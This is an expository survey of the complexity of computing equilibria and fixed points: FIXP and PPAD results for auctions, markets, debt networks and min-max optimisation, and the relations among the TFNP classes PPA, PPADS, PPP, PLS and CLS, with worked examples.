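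Etessami and Yannakakis linked this difficulty to the square-root sum problem, which is to decide whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ ≤ k for given positive integers d₁, …, dₙ and k. The two sides can be very close. For example, √999,999 + √1,000,001 is less than 2,000 by only about 0.00000000025. With more square roots the gap may be much smaller, and comparing the two sides would take too long if it needed exponentially many digits. They wrote that whether this problem is even in NP had been a major open question since the 1970s.

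The reduction first tests in polynomial time whether the two sides are equal. If they are not, it builds a game with a single equilibrium, in which the first player's probabilities for two actions are proportional to √d₁ + … + √dₙ and k. A fourth player again bets on the more likely of the two, and so plays a particular action with probability 0 or 1. Any approximation of that probability with an error below 1/2 is enough to determine which side is larger. If a near-equilibrium always had a short certificate that it was close to an exact one, the square-root sum problem would be in NP. A similar construction gives almost the same gap with three players.

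Finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game remains hard even when we know which actions the players use. The hardness reduction still works if the game is guaranteed to have only one equilibrium, in which every player uses every action. In a two-player game, knowing the actions reduces the problem to linear programming.

The choice of task can also affect the complexity within a single model. In Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games, two players with opposed interests move between states and collect rewards, and the game has some chance of stopping at every step. The value of such a game is a coordinate of the fixed point of a contraction, so approximating it is in PPAD. But deciding whether the value is at least a given fraction is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem.

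### Piecewise-linear functions give back PPAD

If an arithmetic circuit may multiply only by constants and may not divide one variable by another, the function it computes is piecewise-linear, because addition is linear and each maximum or minimum selects one of two linear expressions. Etessami and Yannakakis called the resulting class of fixed-point problems Linear-FIXP and proved that it equals PPAD.

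To show that Linear-FIXP is contained in PPAD, they turn an approximate fixed point into an exact one:

1. Find a point y that f moves by less than 2⁻ᵐ, where m is a polynomial bound chosen for step 3. This search is in PPAD.
2. Evaluate the circuit at y and record which input each maximum and minimum gate selects. These choices determine a region containing y on which f is linear.
3. Use linear programming to find the point in this region that f moves least. The smallest displacement is a fraction with at most m bits in its denominator, so it is either 0 or at least 2⁻ᵐ. Since f moves y by less than 2⁻ᵐ, it must be 0.

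For f(x) = (1 − δ)x, step 1 might return a point far from 0. Step 3 then minimises δx over the interval and finds x = 0.

For the converse, it is enough to write two-player equilibria as fixed points of a piecewise-linear function. Nash's map multiplies and divides variables, so Etessami and Yannakakis used a different one. Their map adds each action's expected payoff to its probability, subtracts the same number from every sum, and replaces negative results with 0. The subtracted number is chosen to make each player's new probabilities add up to 1. In the stag hunt, if both hunters choose stag with probability 1/2, adding the payoffs gives 1 for stag and 5/8 for hare. Subtracting 5/16 from each gives the new probabilities, 11/16 and 5/16. At a fixed point, all the actions a player uses have the same expected payoff and no other action does better, so the fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

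This result explains why multiplication is important in FIXP. It also gives a way to show that problems with rational solutions are in PPAD. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a general method.

### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In a model called throttling, bidders have fixed bids and limited budgets, and each bidder chooses a probability of taking part. A bidder joins the auctions for either all the items or none. In equilibrium, nobody's expected payment exceeds their budget, and anyone with money left over always takes part.

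Here is a small example in which each bidder has a budget of 1:

| Item | Alice's bid | Bob's bid | Carol's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Carol wins only when the higher bidder stays out, and she then pays nothing, so she always takes part. Let a and b be the probabilities that Alice and Bob take part. When Alice takes part, she pays 1 for item 2, and another 1 for item 1 if Bob also takes part, so her expected payment is a(1 + b). If this were less than 1, she would always have to take part, but then she would pay at least 1. So a(1 + b) = 1, and for the same reason b(1 + a) = 1. The only solution is a = b = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which is irrational.

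*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) proved that equations like these capture all of FIXP. Prices alone cannot do this, because a circuit can compute the second-highest bid using only maxima and minima. The proof uses generalized circuits with two kinds of gate. One computes a linear expression and cuts it off at 0 and 1, and the other computes 1/(1 + τx) for a fixed rational τ > 0. Reciprocals make multiplication possible, since 1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x). Taking the reciprocal of this and subtracting x gives x², and squares give products through xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

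Shimizu then built these gates in three auction models. In the second and third, bidders multiply all their values by a single number to get their bids:

| Model | Bidder's choice | Equilibrium condition | FIXP-complete case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | probability of taking part | stay within budget; always take part if money is left | at most three positive bids per item, all different |
| Pacing with a return-on-investment constraint | multiplier from 1 to 1 + δ | pay no more than the value won; use 1 + δ if paying less | every fixed rational δ > 0 |
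| Sponsored shopping | multiplier from 0 to 1 | stay within budget; use 1 if money is left | one advertising slot per product, with every advertisement clicked |

In sponsored shopping, sellers may advertise several products, and the price of a slot is the next lower bid from a different seller. Other researchers had already shown that all three problems are in FIXP and that their approximate versions are PPAD-hard, but neither result implies FIXP-hardness. It is still unknown whether several other problems in FIXP, including finding exact equilibria of some markets, are FIXP-hard.

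### Anonymous games with three strategies

Some anonymous games have only irrational equilibria, even with three players and two strategies. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* proves that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete with three strategies and any number of players. Approximating an exact equilibrium to within a given distance is FIXPₐ-complete. The paper also contains the lower bound for an error of 1/n.

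As in the proof of the 1/n lower bound, labels let a payoff single out one player, but here the payoff must recover that player's probability exactly. Suppose that two opponents choose strategy A with unknown probabilities a₁ and a₂, and strategy B with fixed probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, which serve as their labels. Consider a payoff equal to the number of opponents who choose A, with its sign reversed if an odd number choose B. Its expected value is

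a₁(1 − 2 × 1/4) + a₂(1 − 2 × 1/2) = a₁/2.

The second opponent's value disappears because the first opponent is equally likely to reverse the sign or keep it. Other payoffs select other labels, and if two players share a label, a payoff can recover the product of their values, so the game can multiply exactly. Its equilibria correspond one-to-one with the solutions of the original circuit.

### Proper equilibria

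Some Nash equilibria are implausible. Suppose two friends each get 1 if both go to a concert and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to stay home, but if there is any chance the other friend will go by mistake, going is better. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, introduced in 1978, rules out such cases by assuming that players make mistakes, but make worse ones much less often. In an ε-proper equilibrium, every action has positive probability, and if one action is worse than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of these as ε approaches 0.

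Proper equilibria are defined using a limit, so researchers measure an approximation's error by its distance from an exact proper equilibrium, not by how much a player could gain by deviating. For games given by a table of payoffs, earlier work had shown that finding such an approximation is PPAD-complete with two players and FIXPₐ-complete with three or more. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proved the same for extensive-form games, in which players move in turn and may have hidden information, as in poker. Checking that a two-player equilibrium is proper is NP-hard, so the paper uses a definition of PPAD that does not require solutions to be efficiently checkable.

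Extensive-form games are difficult because players have so many possible plans. A player with 20 yes/no decisions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 plans, and the standard method ranks them all from best to worst. Zhang and colleagues showed that even computing the response defined by this ranking is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. They found a different response that requires ranking only the individual decisions. For example, if every "yes" lowers the player's payoff, the player says yes with a small probability p where that lowers it least, with probability p² at the next decision in the ranking, and so on. For small enough p, some distribution over the million plans matches these probabilities and makes worse plans much rarer than better ones.

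This approach does not extend to polytope games, in which any set of linear constraints can define a player's strategies. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding a proper equilibrium of such a game is NP-hard, even for two players with identical payoffs. The reduction starts from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Alice's most likely mistake is a strategy that encodes an equal division, if one exists, and otherwise a special strategy ranked just below. Bob's best response depends on which strategy that is, so his action in any proper equilibrium shows whether the numbers can be divided equally.

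## Which other problems are PPAD-complete, and how is that shown?

To prove that a problem is PPAD-complete, researchers usually show that it is in PPAD by a general method, then reduce to it from one of a few problems already known to be PPAD-hard.

### Optimisation as a gate

PPAD equals Linear-FIXP, so a problem is in PPAD if its solutions are the fixed points of a piecewise-linear circuit. Many existence proofs describe an equilibrium as a point where everyone is already making their best choice, and each best choice solves an optimisation problem. These proofs nearly provide the required circuit, but they lack a way to solve the optimisation problems inside it. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues supplied one, called a "linear-OPT-gate".

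The gate has to give the right answer only at a fixed point. Suppose a player chooses action 1 with probability p, and this action earns t more than the alternative. The best response is p = 1 if t is positive and p = 0 if t is negative. No continuous circuit can compute this jump, but a circuit can replace p with p + t, cut off at 0 and 1. This leaves p unchanged only if p is already a best response. In the stag hunt, where the hunters choose stag with probabilities p and q, the circuit is

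(p, q) → (p + q − 1/8, q + p − 1/8), cut off at 0 and 1.

Its fixed points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1/8, 1/8), which are the game's three equilibria.

The general gate minimises a convex function of x subject to linear constraints Ax ≤ b. Each step moves x downhill by ε times the slope, and pushes x back hard if it violates a constraint. For example, to maximise x subject to x ≤ b, the circuit raises x by ε and lowers it by 1 if x > b. At x = b, the push can have any size from 0 to 1, so x stays where it is if the push equals ε. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues showed how to compute an ε small enough that the downhill step can never cancel the push from a violated constraint.

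The numbers in b can vary while the circuit runs, but those in A must stay fixed. If the gate could minimise x subject to ax ≥ 1 for a variable a, it would compute 1/a, and a circuit could then map y to 2/y on the interval from 1 to 2. The only fixed point of that map is √2, but a piecewise-linear circuit always has a rational fixed point.

Earlier membership proofs usually either gave a path-following algorithm like Lemke and Howson's and showed that its path could not go to infinity, or rounded an approximate solution to an exact one. Each new problem needed its own argument. The gate replaces many of these arguments and also gives new results, for example on congestion games with piecewise-linear delays and on the rent-division problem in Su's paper. It applies only where exact rational solutions exist. For other problems, the usual approach is to express approximate solutions as approximate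 fixed points of a Lipschitz function.

### Choosing a hard problem to reduce from

A hardness proof is easiest when it starts from a problem that resembles the target. Coloured grids suit geometric problems, and generalized circuits suit problems whose solutions can carry out arithmetic. Pure-Circuit suits problems that allow large errors, because its gates only have to distinguish 0 from 1. Earlier proofs for markets started from two-player games, and had to regulate the prices of certain goods before adding buyers to simulate the players.

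### Markets

In a Fisher market, each buyer has a fixed budget and there is one unit of each good. At equilibrium prices, every buyer can buy a best affordable bundle and the total demand for each good is exactly one unit. A buyer has separable piecewise-linear concave (SPLC) utility if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, and each good is worth less per unit beyond certain amounts. For instance, the first two cups of coffee might be worth 3 each and any further cups 1 each.

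Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets*, proved that finding prices is PPAD-complete for SPLC utilities even if demand may differ from supply by any constant below 1/11. The problem is therefore hard even if it is enough to clear every good to within 9%. Their reduction starts from Pure-Circuit and uses the price of a good to represent the value of a node. Here is a simplified NOT gate:

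1. A buyer with a budget of 1/2 wants half a unit of good u first and spends the rest on good v. Other buyers always take the other half of v.
2. If u costs p, the buyer spends p/2 on it and has (1 − p)/2 left.
3. This money has to buy half a unit of v, so the price of v is 1 − p.

But if v were almost free, the buyer would want v before u. The reduction therefore treats any price below a small threshold as 0, so no price has to be exactly 0.

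The gate works because raising the price of u reduces the demand for v. In markets with gross substitutes, raising one price never reduces the demand for another good, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for finding equilibria. Examples include markets with linear utilities, where each good has a constant value per unit, and Cobb–Douglas utilities, where buyers spend a fixed share of their budgets on each good.

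Complementary goods make equilibria hard to find in some markets but not in others. With Leontief utilities, buyers want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Fisher markets with these utilities are easy because a convex program finds the equilibrium. But in exchange markets, where buyers get their money by selling goods they own, the same utilities make the problem PPAD-hard, as *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) notes.

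*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* raised the threshold for SPLC utilities from 1/11 to 1/9. It also studies a version in which buyers may receive bundles slightly worse than their best ones, by a constant fraction δ. This version is PPAD-hard for some δ if the PCP for PPAD conjecture holds. Conversely, proving such a hardness result for a broad class of markets would prove the conjecture.

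Hylland–Zeckhauser markets assign items, such as places at schools, without real money. Each of N people gets one unit of artificial money to buy probabilities of receiving the items, and each person's probabilities add up to 1. If each person has only two levels of utility for the items, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* shows that if everyone's utilities are 0, a or 1, for any fixed rational a between 0 and 1, finding an approximate equilibrium with error c/N is PPAD-complete for some constant c.

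### Auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose bidders know their own values, hold beliefs about the others' values, and choose bids from a finite list. An equilibrium specifies how much each bidder bids at each possible value. Shimizu reports that, when bidders may hold different beliefs, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete and finding an exact one is FIXP-complete.

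The proof uses generalized circuits. Because beliefs can differ, a bidder can be certain that most rivals value the item at 0 and respond to only a few of them, just as a gate has only a few inputs. A bidder must beat every rival to win, so the probability of winning is the product of the probabilities of beating each one. Addition and ordinary multiplication are hard to produce in this auction, so the reduction instead builds a gate that computes (u + 1)(v + 1)/4 from inputs u and v. Later work found that some versions with shared beliefs are also PPAD-complete.

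In budget pacing, as in sponsored shopping, bidders scale their values by multipliers between 0 and 1 to stay within their budgets, and anyone with money left must use 1. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a budget of 1.5:

| Item | Alice's value | Bob's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 |

In first-price auctions, the only equilibrium has both bidders using a multiplier of 0.015, and each wins one item for 1.5. Second-price auctions have three equilibria. In the first, both use 3/4, and each bidder's losing bid sets the other's price at 1.5. In the second, Alice uses 1 and Bob uses 0.02, so they tie at 2 for item 2, and Bob spends his entire budget on three quarters of it. The third swaps their roles.

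Finding a second-price pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if some constant error is allowed. The problem becomes easy if the number of bidders or goods is constant. In first-price pacing, the multipliers are always unique and can be found in polynomial time by solving a convex program.

### Debts between banks

When banks owe each other money, a bank that can't pay in full divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to their claims. The clearing problem is to find the fraction of its debts that each bank pays. This takes polynomial time with ordinary debts alone, but it is harder with credit default swaps, which work like insurance and pay more when some other bank pays a smaller fraction of its debts.

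Suppose banks A, B and C each owe 1. Each bank's only asset is a swap from a solvent insurer. A's swap pays 1 minus the fraction that B pays, B's depends on C in the same way, and C's depends on A. If A paid in full, C would receive nothing, so B would receive 1 and A would receive nothing, a contradiction. The only solution is for each bank to pay half.

Another PPAD-complete problem is to work out how much of its debt each bank in a network can pay when some of the contracts are credit default swaps, which insure against a bank's default. A bank whose only income is a swap on another bank acts as a NOT gate, because it receives more when the other bank pays less. If the insurer is also in default, the swap payment depends on the product of two unknowns, the fraction of its debts the insurer can pay and the fraction the insured-against bank fails to pay, so exact solutions can be irrational.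 Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston proved in 2017 that finding an approximate solution is PPAD-complete for some small constant error. Ioannidis and colleagues later used Pure-Circuit to extend the hardness to errors of up to about 5%.

### Combing a sphere

By the hairy ball theorem, any continuous field of arrows tangent to a sphere of even dimension, such as the two-dimensional surface of an ordinary ball, must vanish somewhere. Goldberg and Hollender proved that finding a point where the arrow almost vanishes is PPAD-complete.

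For the ordinary sphere, we turn the search into a walk by first cutting out a small patch where all the arrows are nearly parallel. If they are nearly zero there, the search is over. Otherwise, we flatten the rest of the sphere into a disc, cut it into small triangles, and colour each corner according to which third of the compass its arrow points to. As with Brouwer's theorem, a small enough three-coloured triangle gives a solution. The flattened arrows make two full turns as we go once around the edge of the disc, and each turn gives the walk one unmatched entrance. The walk's graph therefore has two known sources, and this variant is equivalent to End of the Line.

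The number of known sources depends on the surface. A doughnut with g ≥ 2 holes gives 2(g − 1) of them. A doughnut with one hole gives none, and the arrows on it need not vanish anywhere.

The proof that the problem is hard starts with a function f from a disc to itself whose approximate fixed points are hard to find. It covers the northern half of the sphere with the displacement vectors f(x) − x and the southern half with the same vectors reversed. A small adjustment near the equator makes all the vectors there point north, so the two halves fit together. Any point where the vector is almost zero then gives an approximate fixed point of f.

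### Min-max optimisation

In min-max optimisation, one player chooses x to make f(x, y) small and an opponent chooses y to make it large. Generative adversarial networks are an example, with one neural network producing images while another tries to detect that they are fake. Finding the best value overall is intractable in general, so researchers look for a stationary point, where neither player can improve at a rate above ε by moving in any permitted direction. If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, the conditions for all x′ᵢ and y′ᵢ in this range are:

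- −(∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ ε
- (∂f/∂yᵢ)(y′ᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ ε

Exact stationary points are the fixed points of gradient descent-ascent, which moves x down the slope of f and y up it:

**(x, y) → (x − ∇ₓf, y + ∇ᵧf), cut off at 0 and 1.**

This map is continuous if the gradient is, so stationary points exist by Brouwer's theorem, and finding approximate ones is in PPAD. But repeating the map may never reach one. For example, the only stationary point of f(x, y) = (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) is (1/2, 1/2). From (3/4, 1/2), the map goes to (3/4, 3/4) and then (1/2, 1). After that it circles the edge of the square forever, returning to (1/2, 1) every eight steps.

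This f is easy for other algorithms because it is linear in each player's variable. More generally, known algorithms are fast if f is convex in x and concave in y. If f is concave in y but not convex in x, they take time polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε. The problem is difficult when f is neither convex in x nor concave in y.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that case PPAD-hard in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), but only when a joint constraint limits which pairs (x, y) the players may choose. The constraint forces x and y to stay close together. Most applications restrict each player's choices separately, and separate restrictions cannot keep x and y close in this way.

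### Product constraints

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that min-max optimization remains PPAD-hard when each coordinate can take any value from 0 to 1. Hardness proofs for games often make one player imitate another. That fails here because the two players, x and y, have opposite aims, so if y gains by moving closer to x, then x gains by moving away.

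Their reduction turns one End of the Line instance into two different problems. One is Pure-Circuit. The other is LinVI, a linear variational inequality, which asks for a point z in a cube that is nearly fixed when we subtract Dz + c, for a given matrix D and vector c, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. LinVI is PPAD-complete even for a constant error. The construction works as follows, with the signs chosen so that x minimises:

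1. Each node q of the Pure-Circuit instance gets two blocks of variables, one controlled by each player. The node has the value 1 if the blocks are far apart, 0 if they are close, and ⊥ in between.
2. A smooth function s_q computes what q should be from the distances at the inputs of its gate.
3. The function f includes the term s_q·H_q, where H_q = (Dx + c)·(x − y), using the blocks x and y at node q.
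4. If s_q = 0, this term disappears, and other terms bring the blocks together.
5. If s_q = 1, the term is active. A stationary point with x close to y then gives a solution to LinVI. If there is no such solution at q, the blocks must be far apart, as the circuit requires.

A stationary point therefore gives either a solution to LinVI or a correct assignment for Pure-Circuit, and either one leads to an endpoint of the original graph. Bernasconi and Castiglioni designed H_q to make it hard to find stationary points where x and y are close. A simpler design would have no such points, but Brouwer's theorem rules that out for gadgets of this type.

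The blocks at q also affect the gates that use q as an input. This adds an unwanted force proportional to the distance between the blocks, with an unknown coefficient Δ. To cancel it, the reduction makes n copies of each block and adds the term Mᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² to copy i, with evenly spaced values of Mᵢ. If Δ = 7.3, for example, the force nearly vanishes in the copies where Mᵢ is close to −7.3. In the other copies, one player moves toward the other, who moves away, until they meet, possibly at the edge of the cube.

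Adding copies can increase Δ, but the range of Mᵢ grows faster, so with enough copies the range always covers Δ. Ignoring a small error term, the distance in copy i is at most proportional to 1/|Mᵢ + Δ|. Over n evenly spaced copies, these distances add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so Δ grows at most like log n, while the range of Mᵢ grows in proportion to n.

The required error ε shrinks only polynomially as the number of variables d grows, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

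In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved without such an assumption that any algorithm that can only query the values of f and its gradient needs a number of queries exponential in d, even if ε shrinks polynomially. The February reduction could not show this because Pure-Circuit has nothing to query. The new proof adds to Pure-Circuit an oracle gate that has to be correct only when all its inputs are 0 or 1.

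### Quadratic polynomials

These functions were complicated, so the problem might still have been easy for simpler ones. In June 2026, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues) proved that it is PPAD-hard for polynomials of degree 2, again with an error that shrinks only polynomially. Degree 1 is easy, so this settles which degrees are hard.

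They first reduced the degree to 3 by replacing the smooth gate functions with terms of very different sizes. The largest terms set a variable to 0 or 1 for each node, depending on the distance between its blocks. Terms smaller by a factor of δ use these variables to compute the gates, and terms smaller by a factor of δ² connect the results to LinVI. Since H_q is quadratic, multiplying it by one more variable gives degree 3.

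Going from degree 3 to degree 2 can't preserve exact solutions. With a quadratic f, gradient descent-ascent is piecewise-linear, so there is always a rational stationary point, whereas some cubic polynomials have only irrational ones. But it is enough to approximate the slope of each cubic term. To replace θ³, whose slope is 3θ², the reduction adds variables z₁, …, zₘ for the maximising player and uses the quadratic polynomial

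**P = Σᵢ (6i/m²)(θ − i/m)zᵢ.**

The maximising player sets zᵢ to 1 if θ > i/m and to 0 if θ < i/m. With m = 10 and θ = 0.45, the first four are 1, so the slope of P in θ is 0.06 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 0.6, while 3θ² = 0.6075. Larger values of m give more accuracy. Other cubic terms are combinations of cubes and lower-degree terms, since

6abc = (a + b + c)³ − (a + b)³ − (b + c)³ − (a + c)³ + a³ + b³ + c³.

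A cube with a negative coefficient can be rewritten using −a³ = (1 − a)³ − 1 + 3a − 3a².

### Two teams with opposite aims

A quadratic f also defines a game between two teams. Bernasconi and colleagues replaced variables with linked copies to get a hard polynomial that has no squared variables and in which each variable appears in at most three terms. Each variable becomes a player with two actions, and the players who control x form one team while those who control y form the other. The result is a polymatrix game in which teammates have the same interests, opponents have opposite interests, and each player interacts with at most three others.

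In 2011, Cai and Daskalakis proved PPAD-hardness for games with three teams and left the case of two teams open. A later result shows that the problem is hard even with two teams of two players each. To use only four players, the reduction divides each team into two groups whose members do not interact, and has one player represent each group, as in the hardness proof for Nash equilibria.

In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026), Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues independently proved the same results. They approximated each cubic term with tangent lines and used extra variables to select the right tangent.

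The problem is hard because teammates choose independently. If the two members of each team could coordinate their random choices, each team would act as a single player, and linear programming would find an equilibrium. If one side is a single player and the other is still a team, the problem is complete for CLS, a class contained in PPAD, when the error is exponentially small. It is still not known whether a constant error is hard to reach with a constant number of players.

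The table gives the accuracy at which each result holds:

| Problem | Accuracy | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher market, linear utilities | exact | polynomial time |
| Fisher market, SPLC utilities | exact, or clearing to within a constant below 1/9 | PPAD-complete |
| Hylland–Zeckhauser market, utilities 0, a and 1 | c/N for some constant c | PPAD-complete |
| First-price auction, differing beliefs | small enough error | PPAD-complete |
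| First-price auction, differing beliefs | exact | FIXP-complete |
| Budget pacing, first-price auctions | exact | polynomial time |
| Budget pacing, second-price auctions | exact, or a small constant error | PPAD-complete |
| Clearing ordinary debts | exact | polynomial time |
| Clearing debts with credit default swaps | error of up to about 5% | PPAD-complete |
| Hairy ball, even dimension | approximate zero | PPAD-complete |
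| Min-max stationary point, quadratic polynomial | exact, or polynomially small error | PPAD-complete |
| Zero-sum polymatrix game, two players against two | polynomially small error | PPAD-complete |

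## How does PPAD relate to other classes, and which fixed points are easier to find?

In End of the Line, every edge has a direction, sources and sinks both count as answers, and the graph may contain cycles. Changing one of these features gives other classes of total search problems. Dropping the directions or accepting only sinks gives classes at least as large as PPAD. Ruling out cycles by adding a number that rises along every edge gives smaller classes, which contain several fixed-point problems that seem easier than Brouwer's.

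### Edges without a direction

Suppose a circuit lists at most two other vertices for each vertex, in no particular order, and an edge joins two vertices if each is on the other's list. Given a vertex with exactly one edge, the task is to find another such vertex. There must be one, because every line has two ends. PPA is the class of total search problems that reduce to this one. It contains PPAD, since we can take any End of the Line instance and ignore the directions.

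The search problem for Tucker's lemma, whose path-following proof gives the edges no natural direction, is PPA-complete. Consensus halving is also PPA-complete. In this problem, n people may value the parts of a cake differently, and the cake is represented by the interval from 0 to 1. The task is to make at most n cuts and label each piece + or − so that everyone thinks the + pieces are worth almost exactly half the cake. Suppose Alice values all parts equally and Bob values only the left half. Cuts at 1/4 and 3/4 work if the middle piece is labeled + and the others −, because the middle piece contains half of the cake and half of the part Bob values.

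A solution exists because of a symmetry between the two labels. We can describe a division x by n + 1 numbers whose absolute values add up to 1. Each number's absolute value is the length of a piece, and its sign is the piece's label. Let F(x) list, for each person, the value of the + pieces minus the value of the − pieces. Swapping all the labels turns x into −x and reverses the sign of every difference, so F(−x) = −F(x). By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous function from an n-dimensional sphere to n-dimensional space with this property is zero somewhere. Filos-Ratsikas and Goldberg proved in 2018 that finding an approximate solution is PPA-complete.

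Emil Jeřábek found a randomised reduction from factoring whole numbers to a problem in PPA, but nobody knows of such a reduction to a problem in PPAD.

### Accepting only sinks

PPADS is the class of total search problems that reduce to finding a sink in an End of the Line instance. Every sink also solves End of the Line, so PPADS contains PPAD. The standard complete problems for PPADS include a circuit or a Turing machine in their input, and Daskalakis had asked for a natural complete problem that doesn't. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* showed in September 2026 that finding this kind of equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game is such a problem.

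In a nondegenerate game, both players use the same number of actions, k, at any equilibrium. Add a constant to all the payoffs to make them positive, and let A and B be the k × k tables of Alice's and Bob's payoffs for the actions in use. The index of the equilibrium is the sign of

**(−1)^(k+1) · det A · det B.**

In the stag hunt, the equilibria where both players hunt stag or both hunt hare have k = 1, so their index is +1. For the mixed equilibrium, adding 1 to every payoff makes both determinants 9/8, and (−1)³ = −1, so the index is −1. The indices of a game's equilibria always add up to +1, so at least one equilibrium has index +1.

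The lines of the Lemke–Howson algorithm run from index −1 to index +1, so equilibria of index +1 are sinks, and finding one is in PPADS. Finding one is also PPADS-hard, because the paper's reduction from graphs to games matches sinks with equilibria of index +1.

The index also has a meaning in game theory. An equilibrium of a nondegenerate game has index +1 exactly when we can make it the only equilibrium by adding actions that are inferior replies to it. We can do this for either pure equilibrium of the stag hunt, but not for the mixed one.

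The result assumes that the game is nondegenerate, and checking this is coNP-complete. The problem remains PPADS-complete for arbitrary games if the solver may instead return a "nonregular" equilibrium, for which the index is undefined.

### Pigeons and potentials

PPP is based on the pigeonhole principle. A circuit C maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings, and the task is to find either a string that C maps to 0 or two strings that C maps to the same string. If C maps nothing to 0, its 2ⁿ inputs have only 2ⁿ − 1 possible outputs, so at least two inputs must have the same output.

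PPP contains PPADS. Let C map each vertex of an End of the Line instance to its successor, or to itself if it has none. Nothing maps to 0, because 0 is a source. Two vertices collide only if one is a sink and the other is its predecessor. In the 3-bit example, 011 and 110 both map to 110. No reduction is known in the other direction, because a general circuit C doesn't come with a circuit P for computing predecessors.

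PLS, short for "polynomial local search", has no circuit P either. Its input is a circuit S that gives a possible move from each vertex and a circuit V that assigns each vertex a whole number, called its potential. The task is to find a vertex whose move doesn't raise the potential. A vertex with the highest potential is always a solution. For example, suppose each pair of people in a group has a rivalry score, and we want to split the group into two teams so that the total rivalry between the teams is high. We can keep moving one person at a time to the other team as long as this total increases. Finding a split that no single move improves is PLS-complete.

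| Class | Input | What to find |
|---|---|---|
| PPAD | directed lines and cycles, with one known source | another source or any sink |
| PPADS | the same | any sink |
| PPA | undirected lines and cycles, with one known end | another end |
| PPP | a function on n-bit strings | a string that maps to 0, or two that collide |
| PLS | moves that raise a potential | a vertex with no move |

The known inclusions among these classes are PPAD ⊆ PPA and PPAD ⊆ PPADS ⊆ PPP. In the black-box model, where reductions may query the circuits but not inspect them, there are no others. Beame and colleagues proved several of these separations in 1998, and *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP* (2022) proved the last one, that PPP does not contain PLS. A reduction that inspects the circuits could still show that two of the classes are equal. Ruling that out would prove P ≠ NP.

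### A line with a potential

Some problems belong to both PPAD and PLS. The obvious complete problem for this intersection is artificial, because it combines an End of the Line instance with an unrelated PLS instance and asks for a solution to either one. In 2011, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proposed a more natural class, CLS ("continuous local search"), for problems in which a continuous function moves points and a continuous potential measures progress. They conjectured that CLS is smaller than PPAD ∩ PLS.

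End of Potential Line is a discrete version of the same idea. It adds a potential V to End of the Line, and the solver may also return an edge along which V fails to rise. EOPL is the class of problems that reduce to End of Potential Line. In 2021, Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani disproved the conjecture by showing that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS. Göös, Hollender and colleagues then proved in *Further Collapses in TFNP* (2022) that **EOPL = CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS**. The equality also holds in the black-box model, where they had tried to separate EOPL from CLS.

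The difficulty in the proof is that different vertices of a PLS instance can move to the same vertex, while lines must never merge. The reduction uses the End of the Line instance to disguise the merging:

1. Draw two columns, each with a copy of all N vertices of the End of the Line instance. Join the left copy of each vertex to the right copy of its successor, or to its own right copy if the vertex is isolated. N lines enter on the left, but none reaches the right copy of 0, so N lines seem to become N − 1. This works except at endpoints. In the 3-bit example, eight lines enter and six get through. The other two stop at the sinks 110 and 100, and a new line starts at the source 001.
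2. Repeat the gadget to remove one line at a time. For example, 42 repetitions seem to turn 49 lines into 7.
3. Suppose the PLS instance has K vertices. Replace each one with a gadget that seems to turn K² lines into K. The K² places on the left include K places for each possible predecessor, so a line's position shows where it came from, and a circuit can compute the way back.
4. Use the column number as the potential. A line can stop only at a solution of the PLS instance or at an endpoint of the End of the Line instance.

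These four steps prove the version of the theorem for sinks, which says that PLS ∩ PPADS is the class of problems that reduce to finding a sink of a line with a potential. The steps also create new sources at the places reserved for predecessors that do not exist. End of Potential Line accepts sources as answers, so proving the full theorem requires refining the construction.

### Where gradient descent stops

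Gradient descent looks for a low point of a smooth function f by repeatedly taking small steps down its slope. On the unit square, each step replaces x with x − η∇f(x), where η is the step size, and then clips each coordinate to between 0 and 1. The method stops at a point that this map barely moves, called a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. Finding a KKT point is in PPAD because such a point is an approximate fixed point of a continuous map, and in PLS because each step lowers f.

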